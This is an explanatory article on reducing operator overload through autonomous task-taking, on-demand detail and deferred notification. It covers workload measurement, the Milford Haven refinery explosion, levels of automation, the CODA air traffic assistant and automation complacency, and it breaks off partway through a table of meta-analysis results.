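# Autonomous task-taking, on-demand detail and deferred notification as ways to reduce operator overload

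## What overload is and where a designer can intervene

An operator, whatever their job title, is the person responsible for supervising an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Operator overload occurs when that person faces more alarms, messages and decisions than they can deal with in the time they have. Engineers have struggled with it for decades in power stations, refineries, cockpits and hospitals. It now also occurs in security centres and in software work, where one person may oversee several AI systems at once.

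Designers have tried to reduce operators' load by having the system do some of the work, show a summary and give details only on request, or hold messages until the operator has time for them. Operators need to know what is going on to do their job, and each of these methods can make that harder.

### A dispatcher's shift

Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026), in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, report interviews with six dispatchers who oversee power generation and distribution from the control room of a German energy supply company. The dispatchers described long, monotonous periods of watching screens, when their attention slipped. When part of the network fails, alarms, phone calls and decisions under pressure arrive together. The dispatchers found this sudden change from calm to pressure especially exhausting, and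 said it could leave them nervous or even angry. Six people at one company is a small sample, but their shifts show why average workload can be misleading. Averaging a few minutes of overload with a long quiet period gives a figure that looks manageable.

Researchers use the term supervisory control for work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes, instead of performing each action. Pilots moved into this role as automation took over more of the flying. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how they must pay constant attention, over long periods, to systems that fail rarely and without warning.

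A dispatcher needs situation awareness to intervene well. In a widely used model by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, this means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. These can fail separately. A dispatcher may see that a line has tripped (perception) without realising that a neighbouring line now carries its current (understanding), or may realise this but not foresee that the neighbour will overheat in twenty minutes (anticipation). Awareness is also distinct from workload, because a dispatcher with nothing to do can still have a very poor idea of the state of the network.

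### Too much work, and too little

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that their current tasks take up. Working memory is the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, collected more than 60 definitions of mental workload and found none that the whole field accepts. Most of them relate a task's demands to a person's finite resources, but different researchers express that relation as a difference, a proportion or a ratio.

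Longo and colleagues noticed that most of the definitions in this collection leave out cognitive overload, because they treat demand as a portion of what a person can give. In cognitive overload, tasks demand more than the operator can give, so the operator misses some, delays others or does them badly.

The international standard ISO 10075-1 distinguishes mental stress, the outside pressures on a person, from mental strain, the immediate effect of those pressures on that person. Rey-Becerra and colleagues explain that two people working under identical conditions can experience quite different strain because their skill, experience and ways of coping differ. A designer can directly influence only the stress.

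The other complication is that, according to Wickens's multiple resource theory, attention draws on partly separate resources for seeing and hearing, for spatial and verbal material, and for taking in information and responding. Tasks interfere with each other most when they draw on the same resource. A dispatcher can look at a network map while listening to a colleague on the phone, but reading two lists of alarms at the same time is much harder, even if the total number of words is no greater.

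Too little work can also hurt an operator's performance. Norman Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the 1940s and 50s established that people get worse over time at catching rare signals. *Underload on the Road*, which applies this finding to drivers of partly automated cars, reports that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. Researchers disagree about the cause. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes one account, in which monotony causes boredom and attention drifts to the person's own thoughts. As support, it cites worse performance on some undemanding tasks than on two tasks at once. Another account, malleable attentional resources theory, holds that attentional capacity shrinks when demand falls, so an operator who has been idle for an hour would have less attention available when an alarm sounds.

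Underload and overload both worsen performance, whatever the mechanism. *Examining the Mental Workload Associated With Digital Health Technologies in Health Care* adds that this holds in medicine however competent or experienced the clinician is. A designer can therefore take too much work away from an operator. One risk of doing so is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people lose awareness and readiness and are then slow or wrong when they have to take over from automation.

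### How researchers measure workload

The most common instrument is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, draws on 16 experiments ranging from simple laboratory tasks to supervisory control and aircraft simulation. After a task, the operator marks six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and the operator's own performance. In NASA's manual, each scale is a line with 20 equal intervals, and the mark's position gives a score from 0 to 100.

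Then come the weights. The operator goes through every possible pair of scales, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15. The overall score is:

score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose a dispatcher rates time pressure at 90 (weight 5), mental demand at 80 (weight 4), effort at 70 (weight 3), frustration at 60 (weight 2), performance at 40 on a scale from good to poor (weight 1) and physical demand at 10 (weight 0). The weighted ratings add up to 1,140, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 76. A plain average of the six ratings gives 58, largely because it counts physical demand, which hardly figures in the job, as heavily as time pressure. Many researchers skip the weights to save time. *Investigating the Task Load*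 (2025) compared questionnaires with no weights, with a compact weighting step and with a weighting step close to the original paper version. It favoured keeping the weights because they offered more insight at a reasonable burden on participants.

People usually fill in such a questionnaire after the task, so one score has to cover both the calm minutes and the awful ones. It helps to have people rate the task while they watch a replay. The NASA manual mentions a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation in which these later ratings agreed closely with ratings from the task itself. Scores are also hard to compare across people, since one dispatcher may give a score of 76 to the same workload that another scores at 60.

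Performance is a more direct measure, but it can mislead on its own. An operator may keep the error rate down by working much harder, so errors don't rise until the operator has no more effort to add. To detect this hidden effort, researchers add a secondary task, such as responding to a light during the main task. Slower responses mean the operator has less spare capacity. However, the secondary task can disturb the main one, and Longo and colleagues note that it detects only large changes in workload.

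Physiological signals can be measured without asking the operator questions or adding a task. Heart rate and breathing rate generally rise with workload, and pupils widen. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record shifts in the brain's electrical rhythms, and near-infrared sensors track changes in its blood flow. But physical exertion also raises heart rate, and pupils react to the lighting in the room. Pupils also stop responding once overload has set in, which is when a supervisor would most want the reading. Methods that recognise high workload from brain signals during one task do badly on a different task, and Longo and colleagues call their performance across tasks "highly unsatisfactory". This makes it harder to use such a signal as a trigger, the measurement or event that makes a system start or stop helping.

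The simplest measure of load is the time the work requires divided by the time available. *Operator work load* tested three measures on a large interactive computer system, and only this ratio and the operator's own rating of time stress proved both significant and easy to use. *Combining time and intensity effects assessing operator information processing load* describes a model, examined in simulated air traffic control, in which load results directly from the ratio of the time needed to process the information to the time allowed for a decision. In this model, a harder problem adds load because it takes longer to think through, so the ratio needs no separate measure of difficulty. A designer can also calculate the ratio before anyone builds the system.

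### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire that put the crude distillation unit out of action. That morning, staff shut down all the units of the Pembroke Cracking Company except the fluidised catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. There was an explosion about five hours after the trouble began.

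*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the sequence. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing liquid hydrocarbon into a vessel with a closed outlet. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system and the flare line, which could not handle it, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped and ignited about 110 metres from the flare drum. The last fires went out on the Tuesday evening.

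HSE's list of failures includes an excessive number of alarms, which made the operators' response less effective. The official 1997 investigation report records 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, with two operators to handle them. If reading, understanding and acting on each alarm took only ten seconds, which is optimistic, the alarms would have required about 46 minutes of work. The two operators had 22 minutes between them, so their load by the time ratio would have been above 200%.

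Overload was one cause among several. The valve reading was wrong, maintenance had been inadequate, the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Rearranging the alarms would not have repaired the valve, but HSE also found that the control panel graphics did not give the necessary overview of the process. A view of the flow into and out of the vessel might have exposed the false reading. The operators had far too much information but still lacked the piece they needed, so the number of alarms alone is a poor guide to what a control room should show.

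### An operator at 133%

A smaller, invented case makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The figures are illustrative and come from no real control room. An operator receives 40 events an hour, and each needs 2 minutes of attention:

40 events × 2 minutes = 80 minutes of work in a 60-minute hour, a load of 133%

Working without a pause, the operator clears 30 of the 40 events that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by 10 an hour. After three hours, 30 events are waiting, and a new event handled in turn would wait an hour. In practice, operators skim the queue, or they deal with whatever looks worst and let the rest go. This works unless a serious event looks minor.

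To bring the load down to 100%, someone or something has to remove 20 minutes of work an hour, or 10 events. The operator would still have no slack and, because events tend to come in clusters, would fall behind at the first cluster. A common rule of thumb is that a workable load takes up about 30% to 70% of the time on shift. For this operator, 70% is 42 minutes of work an hour, or 21 events, roughly half of what now arrives.

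### What a designer can change

*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) classifies the ways a system can change its behaviour during use to suit the situation. Earlier classifications concentrated on moving tasks between person and machine, which this taxonomy treats as one of four kinds of change.

| Question | What the system changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
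| Who? | Which tasks fall to the person and which to the machine | A target-identification system classifies routine targets and leaves the difficult ones to the operator |
| When? | The timing, priority and duration of tasks | An airliner's alerting system suppresses minor warnings during takeoff and landing |
| How? | The way information passes between person and system, including layout, sensory channel and who has the final say | A message system stops sending soldiers each message on arrival and lets them fetch messages when they have time |
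| What? | The information itself: its quantity, level of abstraction and quality | A car's map shows street detail in town and a wider view on the highway |

Reading an alarm aloud instead of printing it changes how the information reaches the operator but leaves the information largely the same. Replacing twelve alarms with one line that names the failed pump changes what the operator is told.

Real systems usually span more than one row of the table. When the Communications Scheduler, the soldiers' message system in the table, detects high workload, it takes over the sorting of messages (who), changes the order in which they appear (when) and makes the soldier fetch them (how). An adaptive system can also respond wrongly to a situation. Feigh and colleagues give the example of a pilot with a failed engine who receives routine weather updates instead of nearby landing sites.

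Three strategies for reducing overload fit this scheme. In autonomous task-taking, the system performs a function the operator would otherwise perform, which changes the "who". In on-demand detail, the system shows a summary and gives the underlying information only when the operator asks. This changes the "what", and also the "how", because the operator now has to fetch the detail. In deferred notification, the system detects something the operator should know about but is designed to report it later, which changes the "when".

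The taxonomy includes other interventions besides these three. The most obvious is changing the sensory channel, since a spoken alert can reach an operator whose eyes are busy. Multiple resource theory suggests that such an alert would interfere less with a visual task than another line of text would. A system can also rearrange its display or highlight what matters without changing any task, message or deadline.

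Other remedies lie outside the system. In its *Human factors* guidance, HSE tells employers to assess workload for emergencies as well as normal running, and to consider whether tasks could move to other team members or shifts. It also advises issuing permits to work at several times of day if everyone needs one at the start of the shift. If a second, equally skilled person took half the events from the operator at 133%, each would have a load of 67%, but the employer would pay another salary and the two would spend some time coordinating.

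Removing bad alarms at source may take even less effort. Worn sensors, badly set thresholds and duplicate messages add to the event count without giving the operator anything to act on. If 10 of the 40 events in the example were bad alarms, removing them would cut the load from 133% to 100% without automating, summarising or delaying anything.

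## Autonomous task-taking: which work the system takes and how much load that removes

Fixing bad alarms helps only with events that need no response. Real events still require work, and the most direct way to relieve the operator is to have the system do some of it.

Automation counts as autonomous task-taking only if it does work that the operator would otherwise do, such as restarting a pump after a brief power dip. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cites a widely used definition of automation as a machine's execution of a function that a human previously carried out. The Commission dropped the reference to the human from its own definition because modern plants include functions that nobody expected a person to perform. Automating those functions may improve the plant, but it takes no work away from the operator.

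Task-taking also differs from advice, where the system recommends something and the operator still decides. HARVIS, an experimental cockpit assistant, compares an approaching aircraft's speed, glide path and configuration with limits based on expert pilots' knowledge. If the approach is too far outside those limits, HARVIS suggests a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with seven professional pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. Their go-around decisions became significantly more accurate and timely, but their overall mental workload did not fall significantly, though seven pilots are too few to rule out a small reduction. Good advice doesn't necessarily reduce workload, because the pilot still has to judge it and fly the aircraft. In another study, HARVIS proposed new routes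 after bad weather or a system failure, and pilots reported that it sometimes displayed so much data that their workload went up.

### Stages and levels

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a function into four stages that roughly follow how a person deals with an event. Here are the stages for the dispatcher whose power line has tripped.

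| Stage | What the system could do when a line trips |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Gather the readings from the affected area on one screen |
| Analysing information | Calculate that the neighbouring line will overheat in twenty minutes |
| Choosing an action | Pick a switching sequence that moves the current elsewhere |
| Carrying out the action | Operate the switches |

A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A system might do all the analysis and leave the choice entirely to the dispatcher, or it might do no analysis and carry out the dispatcher's commands.

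The time saved depends on which stage is automated, and the easiest stages to automate may be ones that took little time anyway. Suppose, again for illustration, that the 2 minutes an operator spends on an event consist of 20 seconds finding the readings, 60 seconds working out what they mean, 30 seconds choosing a response and 10 seconds carrying it out. Automating the last stage for all 40 events in an hour saves less than 7 of the 80 minutes. Automating the analysis could save up to 40 minutes, minus the time the operator spends checking it.

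Within a stage, systems differ in how much authority they have. Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale, which applies most naturally to choosing and carrying out actions. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it only advises, offering a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for approval or a veto. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own rules call for a report at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the operator altogether.

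### Permission and veto

At level 5 the system acts only with the operator's permission, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. The operator can stop the action at either level, but if the operator does nothing, only the level 6 system goes ahead.

Overloaded operators often don't respond to requests because their attention is elsewhere. If the system needs permission to act, its requests wait with everything else, and the tasks it could take over are delayed during the busiest minutes of the shift. Under a veto rule, the system acts unless the operator objects, so the work gets done, but possibly without anyone having looked at it. A veto rule therefore suits actions that are easy to reverse and do little harm if they are wrong.

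The operator's chance to veto an action also depends on the length of the veto window. Suppose the operator in the running example is constantly busy and finishes each 2-minute event before looking at anything else. If the system announces an action at a random moment and allows 15 seconds for a veto, the operator reaches a gap between events in time for only one in eight announcements (15 ÷ 120). With a 5-second window, this falls to one in 24. In all other cases, the operator must either interrupt an event or let the action through unseen.

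### Doing the work and answering for it

When a system takes over a task, the operator usually remains responsible for the result. If the system re-energises a power line while a repair crew is working on it, the dispatcher will have to explain why nobody stopped it.

An operator who does a task also learns from it. Someone who restarts a pump knows that it stopped, has some idea why, and notices if it sounds wrong. When the system restarts the pump instead, the operator has to monitor it to find these things out, which is new work. Coordination also adds work, because a task may be done twice or not at all if it is unclear whether the operator or the system is responsible for it. The system may also reach its limits and hand back a half-finished task, and the operator then has to work out what has already been done before continuing.

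The running example shows how quickly this new work can eat up the saving. Suppose the system takes 30 of the operator's 40 events an hour, and the operator spends 20 seconds checking each one:

10 events × 2 minutes + 30 checks × 20 seconds = 20 + 10 = 30 minutes, a load of 50%

If each check takes the full 2 minutes, the sum is 20 + 60 = 80 minutes, and the operator has gained nothing. In general:

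minutes saved = events taken × (minutes to do one − minutes to check one)

Having the system take more events reduces the operator's load only if checking an event takes the operator less time than handling it. A common rule of thumb limits work to 70% of an operator's time, or 42 minutes an hour. To bring this operator down to that limit, each check can take at most 44 seconds.

Whether a short check is enough depends on the task. If the system has restarted a pump, one look at the flow reading may confirm that it worked, but if it has dismissed an alarm as harmless, the operator may have to repeat the whole diagnosis to verify that. The operator can also save time by checking only some of the results, or by barely looking at them. This becomes complacency when the operator checks less than the system's actual reliability warrants.

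Tasks that the system hands back take extra time. If it returns 3 of its 30 events, and the operator needs 3 minutes for each because they first have to piece together the situation, the load rises from 30 to 39 minutes. That is still well below 80 minutes, but the extra 9 may come all at once.

The calculation so far also assumes that every event takes equally long. Suppose that 30 of the 40 events are routine and take 1 minute each, while the other 10 are difficult and take 5 minutes each. The total is still 80 minutes. If the system takes all the routine events, and the operator spends 20 seconds checking each one, the operator is left with 50 minutes of difficult work and 10 minutes of checking, a load of 100%. Automating three quarters of the events has removed only a quarter of the work. This pattern is probably common. O'Hara and Higgins criticise designers who automate whatever is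 feasible and cost-effective and leave the operator with the rest, which may not suit the operator's abilities or responsibilities.

Employers may also respond to the time automation saves by cutting staff. O'Hara and Higgins cite an estimate that labour makes up well over half of a nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs, and note that designers of small modular reactors plan to use more automation and fewer staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has identified these staffing cuts as a potential safety issue. In the example, if an employer gave one operator two desks with 30 minutes of work an hour each, that operator would be back at 60 minutes an hour.

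### Workload in experiments

Some of the clearest evidence of a benefit comes from railways. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2015), in *Impact of automation*, compared three levels of automation in a rail signalling simulation. At the lowest level, the signaller was responsible for every train's movement. At the middle level, the system routed trains along predefined paths, and at the highest, an automated agent set routes from the timetable. Signallers' perceived workload fell with each increase in automation, both in normal running and during disruption. At the highest level, performance also varied least between signallers. Route setting is a favourable case because it is repetitive, and checks are probably quick because a signaller can see on the screen where a train is going.

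The results were more complicated in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, by Kaber and Endsley (2004). Participants did a demanding control task and a secondary monitoring task at the same time. The automation ran at a low, intermediate or high level for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, with manual control in between. Kaber and Endsley compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control.

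The level of automation mainly affected how well people did the control task and how well they understood what was happening. Low-level automation, which left most decisions to the person, gave the best performance. Intermediate levels improved situation awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. Perceived workload depended mostly on how long the automation was on. When it ran for more of the time, people also did better at the secondary monitoring task, which suggests that they had attention to spare. However, low-level automation did not give the best performance at the longest automation times. Designing for low workload might therefore lead to a different system than designing for the best performance. This was a laboratory task, and real operators would have more at stake in checking the automation's work.

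*Adaptive Automation of Human-Machine System Information-Processing Functions* (Kaber, Wright and colleagues, 2005), a follow-up in simulated air traffic control, compared automation of the four stages: information acquisition, analysis, decision making and carrying out actions. Only one stage was automated at a time, and the automation switched on when a secondary task showed that workload was high. Participants adapted better when the system gathered information or carried out actions than when it did the analysis or made decisions. This creates a dilemma, because analysis and decision making take up much of the time in a difficult event. One possible explanation is that people can quickly see whether the system has carried out a command, but have to redo a judgement to check it.

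Adaptive automation changes its share of the work during operation without the operator initiating the change. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that it generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. They also call for more use of it in real operations, because few such systems existed to study.

### CODA, an assistant for air traffic controllers

A recent European research project, the COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA), had to decide in detail which work an assistant for en-route controllers may take. These controllers handle aircraft between airports. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe three modes in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*.

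| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors the situation and informs the controller | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking a task and waits for approval | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking a task and allows a short time for a veto | CODA takes the task |

CODA switches modes based on traffic, the number of pending tasks and, where available, an estimate of the controller's mental state from physiological and behavioural signals. It uses current conditions and a short-term forecast. If the estimate of mental state is missing or unreliable, CODA cannot enter Proactive-Strong.

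Veyrié and colleagues give an example in which several aircraft are about to enter the controller's sector while two coordination actions and a piece of routine information are waiting. CODA predicts that the load will rise. Without a reliable estimate of the controller's state, it can only mark a task as suitable for delegation and display an approval button. If a reliable estimate indicates that the controller has little spare capacity, CODA may begin to take suitable tasks. The screen then shows the task, the flight it concerns, a short reason such as high predicted traffic, and a way to veto the handover or take the task back. The controller can reverse the handover until CODA starts to execute the task. After that, the controller must make any correction through normal procedures.

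CODA may take routine tasks, such as changing a transponder code (the number that identifies an aircraft on radar), assigning a standard arrival route or preparing to hand a flight to the next sector. These tasks must have limited consequences, and the controller must be able to see, interrupt and reverse them. CODA must always leave it to the controller to detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft, handle emergencies, issue holding clearances, and change an aircraft's heading, level or speed to keep it apart from others or manage a queue. It also may not take tasks for any flight in a detected or suspected conflict.

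Whether CODA may take a task depends on its purpose and circumstances as well as its type. A speed change meant to smooth the flow of traffic may be suitable, but the same change is the controller's responsibility if it is meant to keep two aircraft apart. A controller may also be delaying a routine instruction deliberately, for example to wait for a pilot to read back a message or to keep options open for the landing sequence. CODA may have no information about such a plan, which is one reason the controller needs to be able to refuse its help.

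These limits make sense for safety, but they also restrict how much load CODA can remove. If routine tasks filled a quarter of a controller's time during a traffic peak (an invented figure), CODA could remove at most a quarter of the load, even if the controller never checked its work. Much of the difficulty of a peak comes from keeping aircraft apart, which CODA leaves entirely to the controller. When CODA takes a task in the prototype, the task moves to CODA's side of the screen and CODA manages it there, but CODA gains no authority to issue clearances that affect separation or to speak freely with pilots.

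### What controllers asked for

The design came out of three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight expert controllers took part, all instructors with more than 15 years' experience, along with three student controllers and two engineering students.

The controllers accepted delegation of routine work but wanted to see what CODA was doing and what its task labels meant. They strongly objected that the planned 5-second veto window was much too short, and suggested 10 seconds, or preferably 15. They also wanted to be able to take back any task that CODA had not started. Because they plan roughly five minutes ahead, they wanted about that much notice of changes. They also asked for a symbol on the radar screen next to anything CODA had altered.

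The controllers did not want a running commentary. To show their own mental state, a single word such as "FATIGUE" was enough, with more detail available on request. One participant said of trusting the assistant, "You don't want to lose time by checking." This demand is difficult to meet because the controllers also wanted to see everything CODA did, the same trade-off as in the running example. They recommended training, demonstrations in 5 to 10 minutes of heavy traffic, and only moderate use so that they would keep their skills.

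The objections to the veto window came up at the last workshop, which only two controllers attended. Their reasons are convincing, but two instructors at one school cannot establish how long the window should be for controllers across Europe. Veyrié and colleagues present the workshops as a way to find requirements and do not claim to have measured CODA's effect on workload, awareness or performance.

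### CODA in simulation

The project tested CODA separately in a simulation in Madrid in March 2025, with four controllers, realistic workstations and people playing the pilots over the radio (Bonelli, 2025, *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*). Traffic rose gradually in one scenario, fell after a busy period in another, and peaked sharply twice in a third.

For technical reasons, the prototype divided whole flights between the controller and the AI, rather than individual tasks as Veyrié and colleagues specify in their design. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the higher level, the system automatically assigned selected flights to the AI, and the controller could take them back. The results therefore concern a simpler and in some ways bolder form of task-taking than the original design.

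Bonelli reports less stress and fatigue, better vigilance and situation awareness, and fewer conflicts between aircraft during peak traffic, but no significant change in mental workload. Bonelli attributes this lack of change to the time controllers needed to learn the system and to having to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. The number of aircraft passing through the sector did not measurably increase during the trial.

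Other accounts of the project are more favourable. A notice on the CODA website lists workload among the improvements, and Causse and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the design paper, write that the simulations showed CODA could effectively balance workload. Bonelli's account deserves more weight here because it treats workload separately from stress and fatigue and explains why workload did not change. However, only four controllers took part, so a real reduction could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

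If the controllers were still learning, as one of Bonelli's two explanations holds, their workload should fall with practice. Under the other explanation, that they were busy watching the AI's aircraft, practice will help only as far as it lets them check faster or safely check less. A longer trial that recorded how much time controllers spent looking at the AI's flights could distinguish between the two explanations.

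## What happens to the person who watches the system work

The controllers who tested CODA in Madrid had to watch a system work, a task whose demands designers easily overlook. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why automating a process can add to the operator's problems instead of removing them.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began with designers who think of the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate whatever they can. Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

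1. Automation takes the routine work, which designers can specify in advance.
2. The operator keeps the work that designers could not specify, which means watching for faults and taking over when something unusual goes wrong.
3. Taking over requires practised skill, a good understanding of the process and up-to-date knowledge of its state.
4. Operators develop and maintain all of these mainly by running the process themselves.
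5. Automation therefore removes the practice that the operator's remaining work requires.

Bainbridge compares how experienced and inexperienced operators move a process to a new level. An experienced operator does it smoothly, with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Manual skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may control the process like a beginner. The swings also make a fault harder to diagnose, because the operator can't tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last action.

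Operators' understanding of the process also fades, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice because people retain little of what they never apply. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned by controlling the process manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

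Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the process is doing right now. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation gets no such preparation.

Having the operator only watch, and call someone else when there is a fault, does not solve the problem. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's vigilance studies, says people can keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to write down readings does not guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if the computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can,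 the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies, and how well the argument applies depends on the plant. If frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice, much of the problem disappears. The most successful systems rarely need help, so their operators may need the most training. The weakest step in the argument is probably the link between routine work and rare emergencies. Restarting pumps every day keeps an operator familiar with pumps but may do little to prepare them for a false valve reading like the one at Milford Haven.

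### Four effects that are easy to confuse

People often describe everything that goes wrong in supervision as complacency. At least four different things can happen, and they need different remedies.

| Effect | What goes wrong | When it develops |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The operator checks the system less than its reliability warrants, and misses its errors | While the automation is running, within about 20 minutes in one experiment |
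| Loss of situation awareness | The operator no longer knows enough about the current state to judge it | While the automation is running |
| Loss of skill | The operator can no longer do the task as well as before | Over long periods without practice |
| Burst of work at takeover | The task, the backlog and the search for the cause all arrive together | At the moment of failure |

Suppose a system that switches power lines automatically makes a mistake. A complacent dispatcher doesn't notice. A dispatcher who checks conscientiously may notice but not know which lines are now carrying the extra current. A third knows what is happening but hasn't switched lines by hand for two years and gets the sequence wrong. A fourth has none of these problems, but six other lines need attention in the same five minutes.

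The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of the awareness and skill that operators need once they take over. Complacency causes harm earlier, by making people slower to realise that a takeover is necessary.

### How complacency develops

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with a total of 40 participants, who used a PC-based flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

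*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about an experiment with this design and 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability and 9 (56.25%) at low reliability. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

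After the fourth block, the group with varying reliability caught more than 80% of the malfunctions the automation missed. The group with constant reliability continued to catch few of them. It made no significant difference whether the automation was 87.5% or 56.25% reliable, so even people whose automation missed 7 malfunctions in every block failed to check it properly. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group improved but never caught up with the other group.

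The results make it unlikely that the constant group was sensibly choosing to spend its attention elsewhere. The varying automation caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, more than the constant low-reliability automation did, yet the people supervising it checked more effectively. They also steered and managed fuel just as well as the constant group, despite their extra vigilance.

Participants in the 1993 experiments detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, however reliable the automation was. They could evidently see the failures but stopped looking for them when they had other work. This complicates efforts to relieve an overloaded operator, because the purpose of automating a task is usually to free the operator for other work.

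The experiments have clear limits. Participants in the 1992 version had only ten minutes of practice. The researchers told them to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also warned them that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision. No control room would accept a system that misses one malfunction in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also limit performance at 99% reliability or higher, but they did not test this.

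### Taking over after a failure

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had participants do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to make or recommend decisions, which then failed. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness participants had lost depended largely on how much control they'd had while the system was working.

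Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. Someone who chooses a route has to compare the alternatives and remembers why most of them were bad, while someone who watches a computer choose sees only the route it picked. If this is right, showing the operator more information would not fully make up for taking the decision away.

Whether operators help carry out actions may also matter. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, compared ways of dividing a control task between a computer and a human operator, using 30 participants. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if they had not been involved in carrying out the actions. This complicates the finding from simulated air traffic control that people adapt well to automation that carries out actions, because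 automation that helps in normal operation may still leave the operator badly prepared for a failure.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) provides some similar evidence from professionals. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulation in which they steered, engaged targets and did a separate monitoring task. Under full automation, the computer found and identified each target and released the weapon. Under partial automation, the pilot kept control of the release. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, so keeping one step of the targeting task did not seem to reduce their attention to other tasks. But the experiment examined attention while the automation was working, so it cannot show how well the pilots would have coped with a breakdown.

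People also need time to take over from an automated system. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of automated driving that reports people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take control. A car on a motorway travels around 800 metres in that time. A control room operator usually has longer, but also has more to find out before taking over.

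In the running example, if the system stops, all 40 events an hour come back to the operator, whose load jumps from 50% to 133%. If the operator first needs 10 minutes to work out what the system has and hasn't finished, they can clear 25 events in the remaining 50 minutes, which leaves 15 waiting at the end of the hour. If each event now takes 3 minutes instead of 2 because the operator is out of practice, they clear about 17 and leave 23 waiting. An operator who was given a second desk because of the time saved would face 160 minutes of work an hour if both systems failed together.

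### Routine gains against failure costs

Individual experiments on these effects disagree. The best-known attempt to combine them is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, which covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Fully manual work ranked 0, and a system ranked higher if it had more authority or automated later stages, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information.

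For each experiment, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently a result rises or falls as automation increases. It runs from −1 (always falls) through 0 (no consistent relationship) to +1 (always rises).

| Measure | Average tau | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | +0.51 | Yes |
| Main task after the automation fails | −0.34 | Yes |
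| Other tasks while the automation works | +0.29 | Yes |
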